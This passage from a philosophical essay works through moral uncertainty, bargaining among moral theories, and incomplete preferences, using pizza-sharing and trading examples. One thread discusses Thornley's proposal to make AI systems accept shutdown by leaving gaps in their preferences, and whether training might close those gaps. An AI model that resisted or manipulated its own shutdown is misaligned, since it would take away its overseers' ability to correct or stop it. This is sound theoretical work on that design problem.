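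Rankings also leave out what she knows about how far apart the options are under each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the Borda rule for theories that provide only a ranking, as they think Kant's ethics does. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and she weights the scores by her credences. Applied to a, b and c, the rule gives a three-way tie, since one theory's order is the reverse of the other's. The tie would be the same whether vaccinating livestock were nearly as good as each theory's favourite or barely better than each theory's last choice, whereas utilities distinguish these cases.

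Strength of preference can help her avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but only if she can compare it across theories. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for utilities if we can rescale each theory's utility function separately and keep all of Arrow's other conditions. The usual response is to give up Arrow's independence condition, so that the comparison of a and b may depend on other options. She can then use those options to fix a common scale.

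### Giving each theory an equal say

The simplest way to do this is to divide each theory's utilities by some measure of how spread out they are. Her score for an option x is then

p₁u₁(x)/s₁ + p₂u₂(x)/s₂,

where p is her credence in a theory, u its utility function and s the spread. The effective weight on a theory is p/s.

Range normalisation sets s to the theory's highest utility minus its lowest. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it as a principle of fairness between theories, since it treats their best options as equally good and their worst as equally bad. Both ranges in the table are 1. If we leave out the credences, which are equal, the hospital scores 1.11, the livestock programme 1.10 and the campaign 1.00, so she builds the hospital.

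That result depends on including the money in the bank, an option nobody wants. Without it, the animal theory's range shrinks to 0.89, because its worst option is now the hospital. Its weight rises by about 12%, and the livestock programme wins with 1.17, against 1.12 for each of the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a similar case in which a grant-maker receives an application to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. This application is worse than another one according to both of his theories, so it should not affect his choice among the rest. They suggest measuring the spread only over options on the Pareto frontier.

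Equating ranges also ignores everything between the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts actions only into permitted and forbidden. If we equate the two ranges over all possible choices, lying to a murderer who is looking for her family becomes as bad on the absolutist theory as all that agony is on the utilitarian one. Even at 1% credence, this outweighs the utilitarian case for lying, so she must let the murderer find her family.

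MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which sets s to the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the theory's mean utility. A theory that puts every option at one extreme or the other has a large standard deviation for its range, so dividing by it reduces that theory's influence. Over the four options in the table, the standard deviation is 0.415 for the human theory and 0.400 for the animal theory. The hospital scores 2.69, the livestock programme 2.70 and the campaign 2.50, so she vaccinates livestock.

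They have two arguments that this is what an equal say requires, both based on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt:

- A theory that considers all options equally good never affects a choice. If we treat utilities as coordinates, a theory's distance from the nearest such indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal influence means equal standard deviations.
- Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of her credence is divided. A tiny increase in her credence in a theory should then improve her choices by the same amount, judged by that theory, whichever theory it is. Only variance normalisation satisfies this if we use the same scale to measure the improvement and to make the choice.

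These arguments are better than any Lockhart offered for the range, but they depend on knowing how to count the options. Suppose she could run the campaign in spring or in autumn, and the season makes no difference. If we list these as two options, the standard deviations become 0.400 and 0.425, and the hospital wins with 2.76 to the livestock programme's 2.66. The animal theory has lost influence because the campaign, its top-ranked option, appears twice.

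MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, and that dividing an option divides its size. This solves the problem with the two seasons, but she still doesn't know whether a hospital and a campaign should start with the same size, and changing the sizes changes the weights.

### Letting the theories bargain

John Nash's 1950 solution to the problem of bargaining does without a common scale. It selects the option or lottery that maximises

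(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point. If we triple the animal theory's utilities, every product triples and the choice stays the same. For unequal credences, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each factor to the power of her credence in that theory.

With the money in the bank as the disagreement point, the products are 0.11 for the hospital, 0.30 for the livestock programme and 0 for the campaign. But a lottery does better. If the hospital has probability p and the livestock programme has the rest, the product is

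(0.5 + 0.5p)(0.6 − 0.49p),

which is highest at p = 0.11/0.98, or about 11%. This gives the human theory 0.556 and the animal theory 0.545. At that point, a slightly higher chance of the hospital would raise one theory's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other's.

Nash derived the formula from four axioms. The first three are that the solution is on the Pareto frontier, doesn't depend on the units of utility, and gives the parties equal utilities if their positions are symmetric. The fourth, which distinguishes Nash's solution from others, is that if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same. It has the same name as Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Arrow's axiom is about changes in the rankings rather than in the available options.

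Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that people object to Nash's version of the axiom because losing options can change the balance of power between the parties, and the axiom prevents the solution from responding. If the campaign becomes impossible, the animal theory can no longer get more than 0.6, but Nash's lottery does not change.

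Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most each party could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Their solution is the point on the frontier where

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂),

so that both get the same fraction of what they could have hoped for. Here it gives the hospital a chance of about 10%, and both theories get about 0.55. If the campaign becomes impossible, the hospital's chance rises to 38%.

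de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, calls the axiom that replaces Nash's independence "restricted monotonicity". If new possibilities appear while the disagreement point and each party's best hope stay the same, neither party should lose. Nash's solution violates this. Suppose the livestock programme becomes more effective for animals, and the animal theory's utility for it rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Under Nash's rule the human theory's utility falls from 0.556 to 0.540, although no option has become worse. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, both theories rise to 0.63.

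Neither rule is the only fair one. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split savings of $5 million. The larger company wanted 80%, arguing that money mattered so little to it that it needed more to benefit equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the company could easily give up 80%. He shows that Nash's axioms can give different answers depending on whether they are applied to each side's gains over no agreement or to its sacrifices from its ideal. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the same answer both ways. So does range normalisation, which Nalebuff derives by relaxing Nash's symmetry axiom to allow several solutions to a symmetric problem.

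For the inheritance, the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Choice | Animal theory's weight relative to the human theory's |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | Hospital | 1 |
| Variance normalisation | Livestock programme | 1.04 |
| Nash | 11% hospital, 89% livestock programme | 1.02 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 10% hospital, 90% livestock programme | 1.02 |

The first two methods choose the weights and then find the best option. The bargaining solutions first select a point on the frontier, and the weights are whatever makes that point maximal. At a ratio of 50/49 (about 1.02), the hospital, the livestock programme and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum, so she could not arrive at either lottery from the weights alone.

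She might also wonder why an 11% chance of a hospital counts as a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor who wants to divide his money between poverty and animal welfare. If both theories' utilities are linear in the money spent, Nash's solution allows him to divide it, but it equally allows him to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. I think they are right, and that much of the appeal of bargaining in such cases comes from a preference for split outcomes that the formula doesn't capture.

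### A parliament with a random ballot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person torn between moral theories should imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version in which the delegates negotiate and cast one vote each, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

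Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts both, and 20% in a prohibition on pork. She would choose the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she picked the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

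The random ballot produces compromise because every vote gives its option some chance of winning, so even a majority has a reason to bargain with a minority. If our donor's two theories have 50 delegates each and don't negotiate, half the delegates vote for the hospital and half for the campaign, which gives the human theory 0.5 and the animal theory 0.555. If they agree that 95 delegates will vote for the livestock programme and 5 for the hospital, the theories get 0.525 and 0.576, so both gain. The animal theory's delegates would not accept Nash's lottery from the table, because it gives them 0.545, less than the 0.555 they get without a deal.

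A random ballot can still select something that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord propose letting the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. In our example the livestock programme wins outright. The human theory ends up with 0.5, the same as without negotiating, because the five hospital votes its delegates bargained for don't affect the result. Newberry and Ord admit that a real parliament would notice the trick, but say we may stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. She can therefore use the method to calculate a compromise, but real subagents who could learn from experience would stop making such deals.

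Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can reach compromises that no weighted sum selects, namely options that both theories find tolerable but that lie below the straight line between the two extremes. Yet under a random ballot, delegates who care about expected utility would reject such an option. Without a deal, their expected utilities already form a point on that line. Any option below the line is worse than that point for at least one side, which would do better to vote for its favourite.

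Without negotiation, a random ballot is incentive-compatible. A delegate's vote matters only if someone draws it, so the delegate should vote for the option that ranks highest under its theory. Negotiation changes this by rewarding extreme opening positions. Suppose a fifth option is a factory farm that would sell cheap meat to the poor, with a utility of 0.95 on the human theory and −1 on the animal theory. The hospital scores higher on both theories, but the human theory's delegates could threaten to vote for the farm unless they get a better deal.

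If the animal theory's delegates believe this threat, failed talks would now give the theories 0.475 and 0 instead of 0.5 and 0.555. If they bargain to Nash's solution from there, the hospital's probability is 59%, compared with about 5% without the threat.

The person can require delegates to vote for their true favourites if talks fail. She can enforce this because she knows both theories and runs the parliament herself. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about lying, which isn't a problem when the person counting the votes already knows every theory's utilities. But a delegate can have bargaining power without bluffing if the other theories rate its true favourite as a disaster. Five delegates out of a hundred who sincerely favour an option the others rate at −10 impose the same expected loss on them as fifty who favour an option rated at −1. Newberry and Ord say that a theory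 can't gain influence overall just by treating more situations as having high stakes. This is true of its number of delegates, but less true of how much the other delegates would concede to keep it from winning.

Using the parliament, or any other form of bargaining, also requires choosing how many decisions to consider at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to prevent human extinction and giving it to the homeless. The donation matters most under her first theory, and the killing under her second. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Nash's solution has her toss a coin for each, and each theory's expected utility is 0. If they bargain over both together, each can concede the choice that matters less to it, and each theory's expected utility is 9. A weighted sum with fixed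 weights reaches the better result either way, unless the weights are very lopsided. Rescaling the theories for each decision would bring back the tie between the options.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge this problem and voting cycles like the one in May's experiment. Holding a single session about her whole life would avoid both, but she could never work out its outcome.

### When no party can leave

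Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that it isn't clear what the disagreement point is for moral theories, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider several candidates, and Nash's solution gives a different answer for each:

| If the theories don't agree | Human theory | Animal theory | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money stays in the bank | 0 | 0 | 11% hospital, 89% livestock programme |
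| Each gets its worst option on the frontier | 0 | 0.11 | Livestock programme for certain |
| A random ballot decides | 0.5 | 0.555 | 5% hospital, 95% livestock programme |

In the first row, the money stays in the bank, as it would until she decides. But she still has all of it, so leaving it there is one more option she can evaluate under both theories. Business partners who separate each leave with something they can use, while neither moral theory can leave with half the inheritance. In the second row, the two utilities usually belong to different options, so no single action would produce both. She could use the random ballot, but nothing makes her do so when she is undecided. The ballot already reflects a view about how much weight each theory deserves, which is what she hoped to settle by bargaining.

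Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores an approach that gives each theory a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it and then lets the theories trade. This supplies a disagreement point, because each theory could spend its own share if they made no deal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like this method. It works best for money, which she can divide, whereas someone who must either keep a promise or break it has nothing to divide. Even for money, the method assumes that each theory is entitled to a share proportional to her credence in it.

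Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the normalised weighted sum. When the parties are moral theories, bargaining's dependence on a disagreement point seems to me a strong reason to agree. A normalised sum also relies on a convention, but that convention at least concerns the theories and the person's options rather than an imaginary breakdown in talks.

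The case for bargaining is better if her subagents are psychological parts that can obstruct each other. If the part of her that cares about animals can keep her from signing the hospital's paperwork, and the other part can keep her from funding the campaign, the money will stay in the bank unless they agree. The disagreement point is then an empirical matter, and a bargaining solution could help predict what she will do. But one part's greater ability to obstruct the other would not show that its moral theory deserves more weight.

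## Two friends and a pizza: whether mutual vetoes must give way to one ranking

When each part of an agent can veto a change, the agent makes only the changes that all of them accept. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that such an agent can do perfectly well without a utility function. His example is a committee of two ordering pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for a pizza with both. But they won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, because the mushroom lover vetoes it, and the pepperoni lover vetoes the reverse swap.

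Nobody can exploit this committee by trading with it, because it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off. It keeps whichever of mushroom or pepperoni it already has, so it isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap in either direction. We could still number the pizzas so that, whenever the committee has a preference, it prefers the pizza with the higher number. But mushroom could come either above or below pepperoni, and Wentworth thought that picking one order would mean pretending that the committee has a hidden preference.

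Some agents with gaps in their preferences need a committee of more than two members. The minimum number of members needed to reproduce an agent's preferences is the order dimension of those preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking puts the first above the second. The order dimension is two for the pizzas, and it can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

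Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with persuading him that vetoes waste opportunities and that subagents able to make contracts will give up their vetoes. The dispute that followed arose from a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to make AI systems accept shutdown by leaving gaps in their preferences. In the proposal's 2025 form, an AI would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would never give anything up to hasten or delay its own shutdown.

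### Trading away a veto

The 2023 example has two friends, David and John, who have to share a pizza:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John can each veto any change. They agree that sausage is best, that plain cheese is worst and that pepperoni beats mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above both pepperoni and mushroom and John ranks below both. So the pair has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni.

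As with the orchestra and the two versions of the law firm, no utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give anchovy the same number as both mushroom and pepperoni, but the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

A simple case with one offer can show what the friends lose by vetoing trades. Half the time they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to trade it for anchovy. The other half, they have anchovy and someone offers to trade it for pepperoni. John vetoes the trade for anchovy and David vetoes the trade for pepperoni, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David's expected utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

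Suppose they sign a contract before they know which offer is coming. John promises not to veto the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the change from anchovy to pepperoni. They then get anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2, without either paying the other.

This contract can fail if one offer is more common than the other. If the friends get the anchovy offer a quarter of the time and the pepperoni offer three quarters of the time, David gives up anchovy too often for the deal to be worthwhile. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the friends draw a random number when they sign to decide whether David's promise takes effect. The friends set the probability that it does to keep anchovy as frequent as it was before the contract, which in this case means 1/3.

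| Chance of anchovy offer, pepperoni offer | Contract | Final pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | None | 1/2 mushroom, 1/2 anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | Both waive their vetoes | 1/2 anchovy, 1/2 pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | None | 1/4 mushroom, 3/4 anchovy | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | Both waive their vetoes | 1/4 anchovy, 3/4 pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | John waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 3/4 anchovy, 1/4 pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.5 |

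Both friends gain 0.25 from the randomised contract. They could also agree on others, since any chance between 1/6 and 2/3 leaves both better off. David wants a low chance and John a high one. Nash's bargaining solution would set it at 5/12.

If both promises take effect, the pair has a complete ranking of the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A weighted sum of their utilities gives the same ranking as long as David has between one third and two thirds of the total weight. If David's promise doesn't take effect, the pair still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but it now prefers both to mushroom. A utility function can represent this by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same number. The pair then behaves like an agent that is indifferent between the two and doesn't trade one for the other.

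### From pizza to any set of options

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent with finitely many options that holds one of them at a time and accepts a trade only if it prefers the new option. They call its preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to an option A, but has no preference between A and a third option C or between B and C. For the friends, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The definition also covers the possibility that van Hees and colleagues raised, that the agent is indifferent but its indifference isn't transitive, and such an agent refuses the same trades whether it is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them.

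They argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always do better by filling in some of the gaps:

1. Let the agent accept C in place of A with probability p, and B in place of C with probability q. Raising p makes C more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent.
2. Set both probabilities to 1, and check whether the agent ends up with C more or less often than it originally did.
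3. If more often, keep q at 1 and lower p. When p reaches 0, C is less frequent than it was originally. The frequency changes continuously, so some value of p in between restores it exactly.
4. If less often, keep p at 1 and lower q instead. (This is how David's promise came to have a chance of 1/3.)

The agent now ends up with C exactly as often as before, but with B instead of A some of the time.

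They also argue that an agent without strong incompleteness already has a utility function. They start with each option in its own group and merge two groups whenever the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other. When no more groups can merge, any two remaining groups have an option x in one that the agent prefers to an option y in the other.

Let z be another member of y's group. The agent has no preference between y and z. If it had none between x and z either, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, so it must prefer one of them to the other. It can't prefer z to x, because it would then also prefer z to y. So it prefers x to z. Repeating this step shows that it prefers every member of x's group to every member of y's group. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use each option's group number as its utility.

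So preferences that don't fit any utility function are unstable, in the sense that the agent could improve on them by its own standards. The vetoes would survive if the friends couldn't agree on a contract, for example because each hid how much he cared about anchovy.

### What the contract takes for granted

The utility function in this argument only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether the friends would choose a guaranteed anchovy pizza over an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom.

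Lotteries also affect whether an agent wants the contract in the first place. In the case with equal chances, signing gets the friends anchovy instead of mushroom if the offer is anchovy, and pepperoni instead of anchovy if the offer is pepperoni. The pair has no preference in either comparison, but John and David sign because the contract raises each friend's expected utility. This doesn't settle whether an agent with the same gaps but no members would sign.

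*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) discusses two principles that conflict in cases like this. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer a gamble that offers better outcomes with the same probabilities. An even chance of anchovy or pepperoni is better by this standard than an even chance of anchovy or mushroom, so the agent should want the contract. Under Statewise Maximality, the agent need not disprefer a gamble that is certain to avoid outcomes it disprefers. Keeping the vetoes is such a gamble, so the agent may refuse the contract. The paper defends Stochastic Dominance. If that principle is correct, the contract is an improvement for any agent with these gaps in its preferences. Otherwise, the argument for the contract works only if the subagents have utilities of their own, and an agent that hasn't made up its mind has no reason to sign.

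The argument doesn't determine which ranking the pair will adopt either. Given that pepperoni beats mushroom, anchovy can go above both (David's own ranking), between them, or below both (John's).

It also assumes that the friends agree about which offers to expect. Suppose David thinks the chance of the anchovy offer is 1/4 and the chance of the pepperoni offer is 3/4, while John thinks the reverse. Each will sign only if the other's promise is at least one and a half times as likely to take effect as his own, and no contract of this kind can satisfy both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, since people with different beliefs can make other deals.

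A stranger feature of the set-up, acknowledged in the original argument, is that the friends look ahead when they sign their agreement but not when they trade. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, anyone with foresight would swap pepperoni for mushroom in order to get sausage. We could fix this by replacing each topping's utility with the value of holding it, including whatever the friends might later get for it. But this value changes as time runs out and as the friends learn who wants to trade, so they would have to agree on a policy rather than a fixed ranking. Alternatively, a designer or evolution could supply the foresight by settling the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead at all.

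A commenter raised a different problem, which is that some choices are irreversible. Suppose that John and David each want to live, and that both would rather have John free than in prison. Consider three outcomes:

- David is dead and John is in prison.
- David is dead and John is free.
- David is alive and John is dead.

The pair prefers John free to John in prison, but doesn't rank either against the outcome in which only David is alive, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. To gain from a contract, the pair would have to go from John in prison to only David alive, and then to John free. This would require bringing David back from the dead, and then John.

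Another commenter answered that a trade nobody can make is just a trade with probability zero. Wentworth agreed, and said that a weaker version of the argument still applies, in which the pair can add the missing preference without losing anything. That is true, but if no trades connect the unranked options, the pair also gains nothing by ranking them.

### Keeping the gaps and planning ahead

Thornley's reply to *Why Not Subagents?* was that the vetoes are only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, and a bad one. He had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions in a way that theorems do not. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. Two of them target completeness:

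- In the single-sweetening pump, the friends have mushroom. Someone offers them anchovy and, if they accept, offers them pepperoni in exchange for the anchovy. With vetoes they refuse the anchovy and keep mushroom, although they could have had pepperoni.
- In the single-souring pump, they have pepperoni. Someone offers them anchovy and, if they accept, offers them mushroom. Vetoes protect them here, because they never trade at all. But an agent that trades freely between unranked options can end up with mushroom, having started with pepperoni.

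Thornley proposed what he calls the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. It works as follows:

1. Consider every available sequence of trades and what each one leads to.
2. Rule out a sequence if another leads to something that is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one.
3. Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

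In both pumps, the friends could end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni, and the rule excludes mushroom because both of them like pepperoni more. In the sweetening pump, they therefore accept the anchovy, and can then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. In the souring pump, they may keep their pepperoni or trade it for anchovy, but they will refuse the last trade, for mushroom. Neither pump works on them, even though they still don't rank anchovy against the other two.

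The rule requires the friends to remember what they had before. At the end of the souring pump, they have to refuse mushroom because they once had pepperoni, even though they don't rank mushroom below the anchovy they have now. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness as a requirement of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), holds that past options shouldn't affect present choices in this way. Hammond's argument for independence relied on a similar condition.

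Thornley has a good answer to this. An agent with circular preferences can also escape money pumps by sticking to a plan, but at some point it has to choose an option it likes less than another available one. An agent with gaps in its preferences never has to do that, because it uses its past only to choose between options it doesn't rank. Even if consulting the past is somehow irrational, an agent that does so is still possible, and it doesn't lose anything to money pumps.

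Thornley then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks agents will complete their preferences to avoid losses. If an agent looks ahead, it can follow the Caprice Rule and avoid the losses without completing its preferences. If it doesn't look ahead, it may end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, but it won't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares such an agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

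This leaves the case of a designer with foresight who sets the preferences of an agent without any. Thornley accepts that the contract can be an improvement there. But the designer could also give the agent foresight, or leave the gaps in because they are useful. I think his dilemma succeeds against the original argument, which was supposed to show what capable agents will do by themselves. It is less reassuring about agents produced by evolution or machine training, because these processes could fill in the gaps without the agent noticing a loss.

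Wentworth responded that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades will come. Thornley extended the rule to cover this uncertainty. The agent predicts what it would do after each possible offer and compares the resulting lotteries. Suppose the friends have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and there is a 60% chance that they can later swap it for pepperoni, which they would do. Accepting gives John an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for mushroom, and David gains as well, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. If the chance is only 40%, John expects 1.8, so the friends may accept or refuse.

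Another commenter thought they should accept however small the chance of pepperoni, because they will end up either with pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, or with anchovy, which they don't rank below it. But then John would have to trade mushroom for a 99% chance of anchovy and a 1% chance of pepperoni. Thornley showed that the underlying principle also leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone doesn't rank a law firm against an orchestra, even if a dollar is added to or subtracted from either. By this principle, she must prefer each of these options to the next: the orchestra, a coin flip between the orchestra minus a dollar and the law firm plus a dollar, the law firm, a coin flip between the law firm minus a dollar and the orchestra plus a dollar, and the orchestra again.

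### Whether the gaps close anyway

Sami Petersen turned this reply into a formal result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His agents' preferences only need to avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. They can be incomplete and even intransitive.

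Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, refines Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) introduced in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong Maximality eliminates every option that the agent likes less than another, and then any option that is as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's rule applies this to plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from its current position, and picks any of them that was not worse than another of these plans from an earlier position. The extra condition only breaks ties, so the agent never has to act against its preferences.

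Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable when it knows which choices are coming. If it is uncertain and makes a new plan at each step, the result still holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If it reasons backwards from the end, the result holds without that restriction. In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) reported that an agent that reasons backwards but follows an ordinary rule, merely avoiding options it likes less than others, can fail to carry out its plans consistently. Petersen lists a paper on the subject as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

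The proofs make no assumption about how many choices or options the agent faces. This matters because Wentworth had suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because they were so small.

So an agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything to money pumps, but the gaps might not last as it makes more choices. Each refusal that depends on the past looks a little like a new preference, and after enough of them the agent might behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

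His answer depends on the difference between what an agent may choose and what it does choose. He imagines a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. It picked a plan arbitrarily and is now carrying it out.

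When the agent encounters choices it never imagined, this answer isn't enough, and some trammelling can occur. Suppose the friends turn down pepperoni for anchovy and then, to their surprise, someone offers them mushroom. They have to refuse it, because they could have had pepperoni. From then on they act as if they preferred anchovy to mushroom.

Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks every pair within a class but no pair from different classes. For the friends, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another. However many surprises the agent meets, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. Here those options are pepperoni and anchovy, the best of each class. If the surprises never introduce new options, no trammelling occurs.

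Wentworth was not convinced. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had the complete preferences that go with it. The trammelling hasn't gone away, in his view, but has all happened at once. Applying the Caprice Rule to the friends' original problem, with equal chances of the two offers, makes his objection concrete. Before they know which offer is coming, they have four policies:

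| Policy | David | John | Matching ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Accept only the trade for anchovy | 3 | 1 | David's |
| Accept only the trade for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | John's |
| Accept both trades | 2.5 | 2 | The contract's |

The rule excludes refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for each of them. The remaining policies all match a complete ranking. If the friends judge policies by expected utility and can randomise between them, the frontier argument applies, so any policy they can't both improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Someone who watched them carry out such a policy couldn't distinguish their behaviour from that of a merged agent with those weights.

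Petersen replied that the set of permitted plans hasn't shrunk. If the agent faces the same options again, it may choose differently, and no single ranking would predict that. An observer who assumed the friends were indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni would also be wrong, since they might still choose pepperoni after a small improvement to the anchovy.

He is right about choices that the friends plan separately. But suppose that they face the same problem every week, and that they follow David's policy one week and John's the next. On average David gets 2.25 and John gets 1.75, and both would have done better by accepting both trades every week. If they had planned the two weeks together, the Caprice Rule itself would have excluded the alternation. (Tossing a coin once to decide between David's policy and John's has the same expected result, so even a single arbitrary choice can be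 costly if the friends make it at random.)

How much of a gap remains therefore depends on how much the agent plans at once. An agent that made one plan for its whole life would act like a merged agent with fixed weights, although its preferences would not have determined those weights. An agent that plans for one problem at a time can keep its gaps and avoid money pumps within each problem, but it may miss gains from planning for the problems together.

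## A market of two traders: group choices that depend on who owns what

David and John had to share one pizza, so any change affected both of them. Traders own their goods separately, and whether a market as a whole accepts an offer can depend on who owns what. John Wentworth once took this to show that a group of rational agents doesn't generally behave like an agent. Nate Soares, whose objections later changed Wentworth's mind, wrote up their argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares wrote both speakers' lines and chose the numbers, but Wentworth told him the dialogue didn't importantly misrepresent his views.

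### Peppers and mushrooms

Alice and Bob each own some peppers (p) and some mushrooms (m). Their utilities are

Alice: log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m
Bob: log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m

A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10. So having ten times as many peppers adds 1 to Alice's utility but only 0.5 to Bob's, and the reverse is true for mushrooms.

An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If one trader owns almost everything in the market, the decision is effectively up to that trader:

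| Main owner | Peppers | Mushrooms | Utility without the trade | Utility with the trade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6.63 | 6.74 | Accept |
| Bob | 120,000 | 20,000 | 6.84 | 6.58 | Refuse |
| Bob | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6.54 | 6.37 | Refuse |

The first two rows are Soares's. In the third, Bob has exactly what Alice had and still refuses, so the market's total stock of peppers and mushrooms doesn't determine what it will do.

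Soares also wanted to show that market prices don't determine the group's choice, so in both of his cases he chose holdings meant to fit a price of three peppers per mushroom. But he got the ratios the wrong way round. At that price Alice would hold six times as many peppers as mushrooms and Bob one and a half times as many, and neither would sell mushrooms for 2.5 peppers each. His point holds with other numbers. Suppose the price is three and the outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts, because she needs only about 50,000 peppers to make up for the loss. If Bob has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses, because he needs 90,000.

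Soares's first answer was that nobody had claimed the market must have preferences over totals. The obvious candidate is preferences over who owns what. Alice gaining 25,000 peppers and losing 10,000 mushrooms is then a different outcome from Bob making the same trade, and an agent can consistently like one and dislike the other. The weighted sums for cake also depended on who got the cake, so this isn't an ad hoc repair.

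### Representative agents

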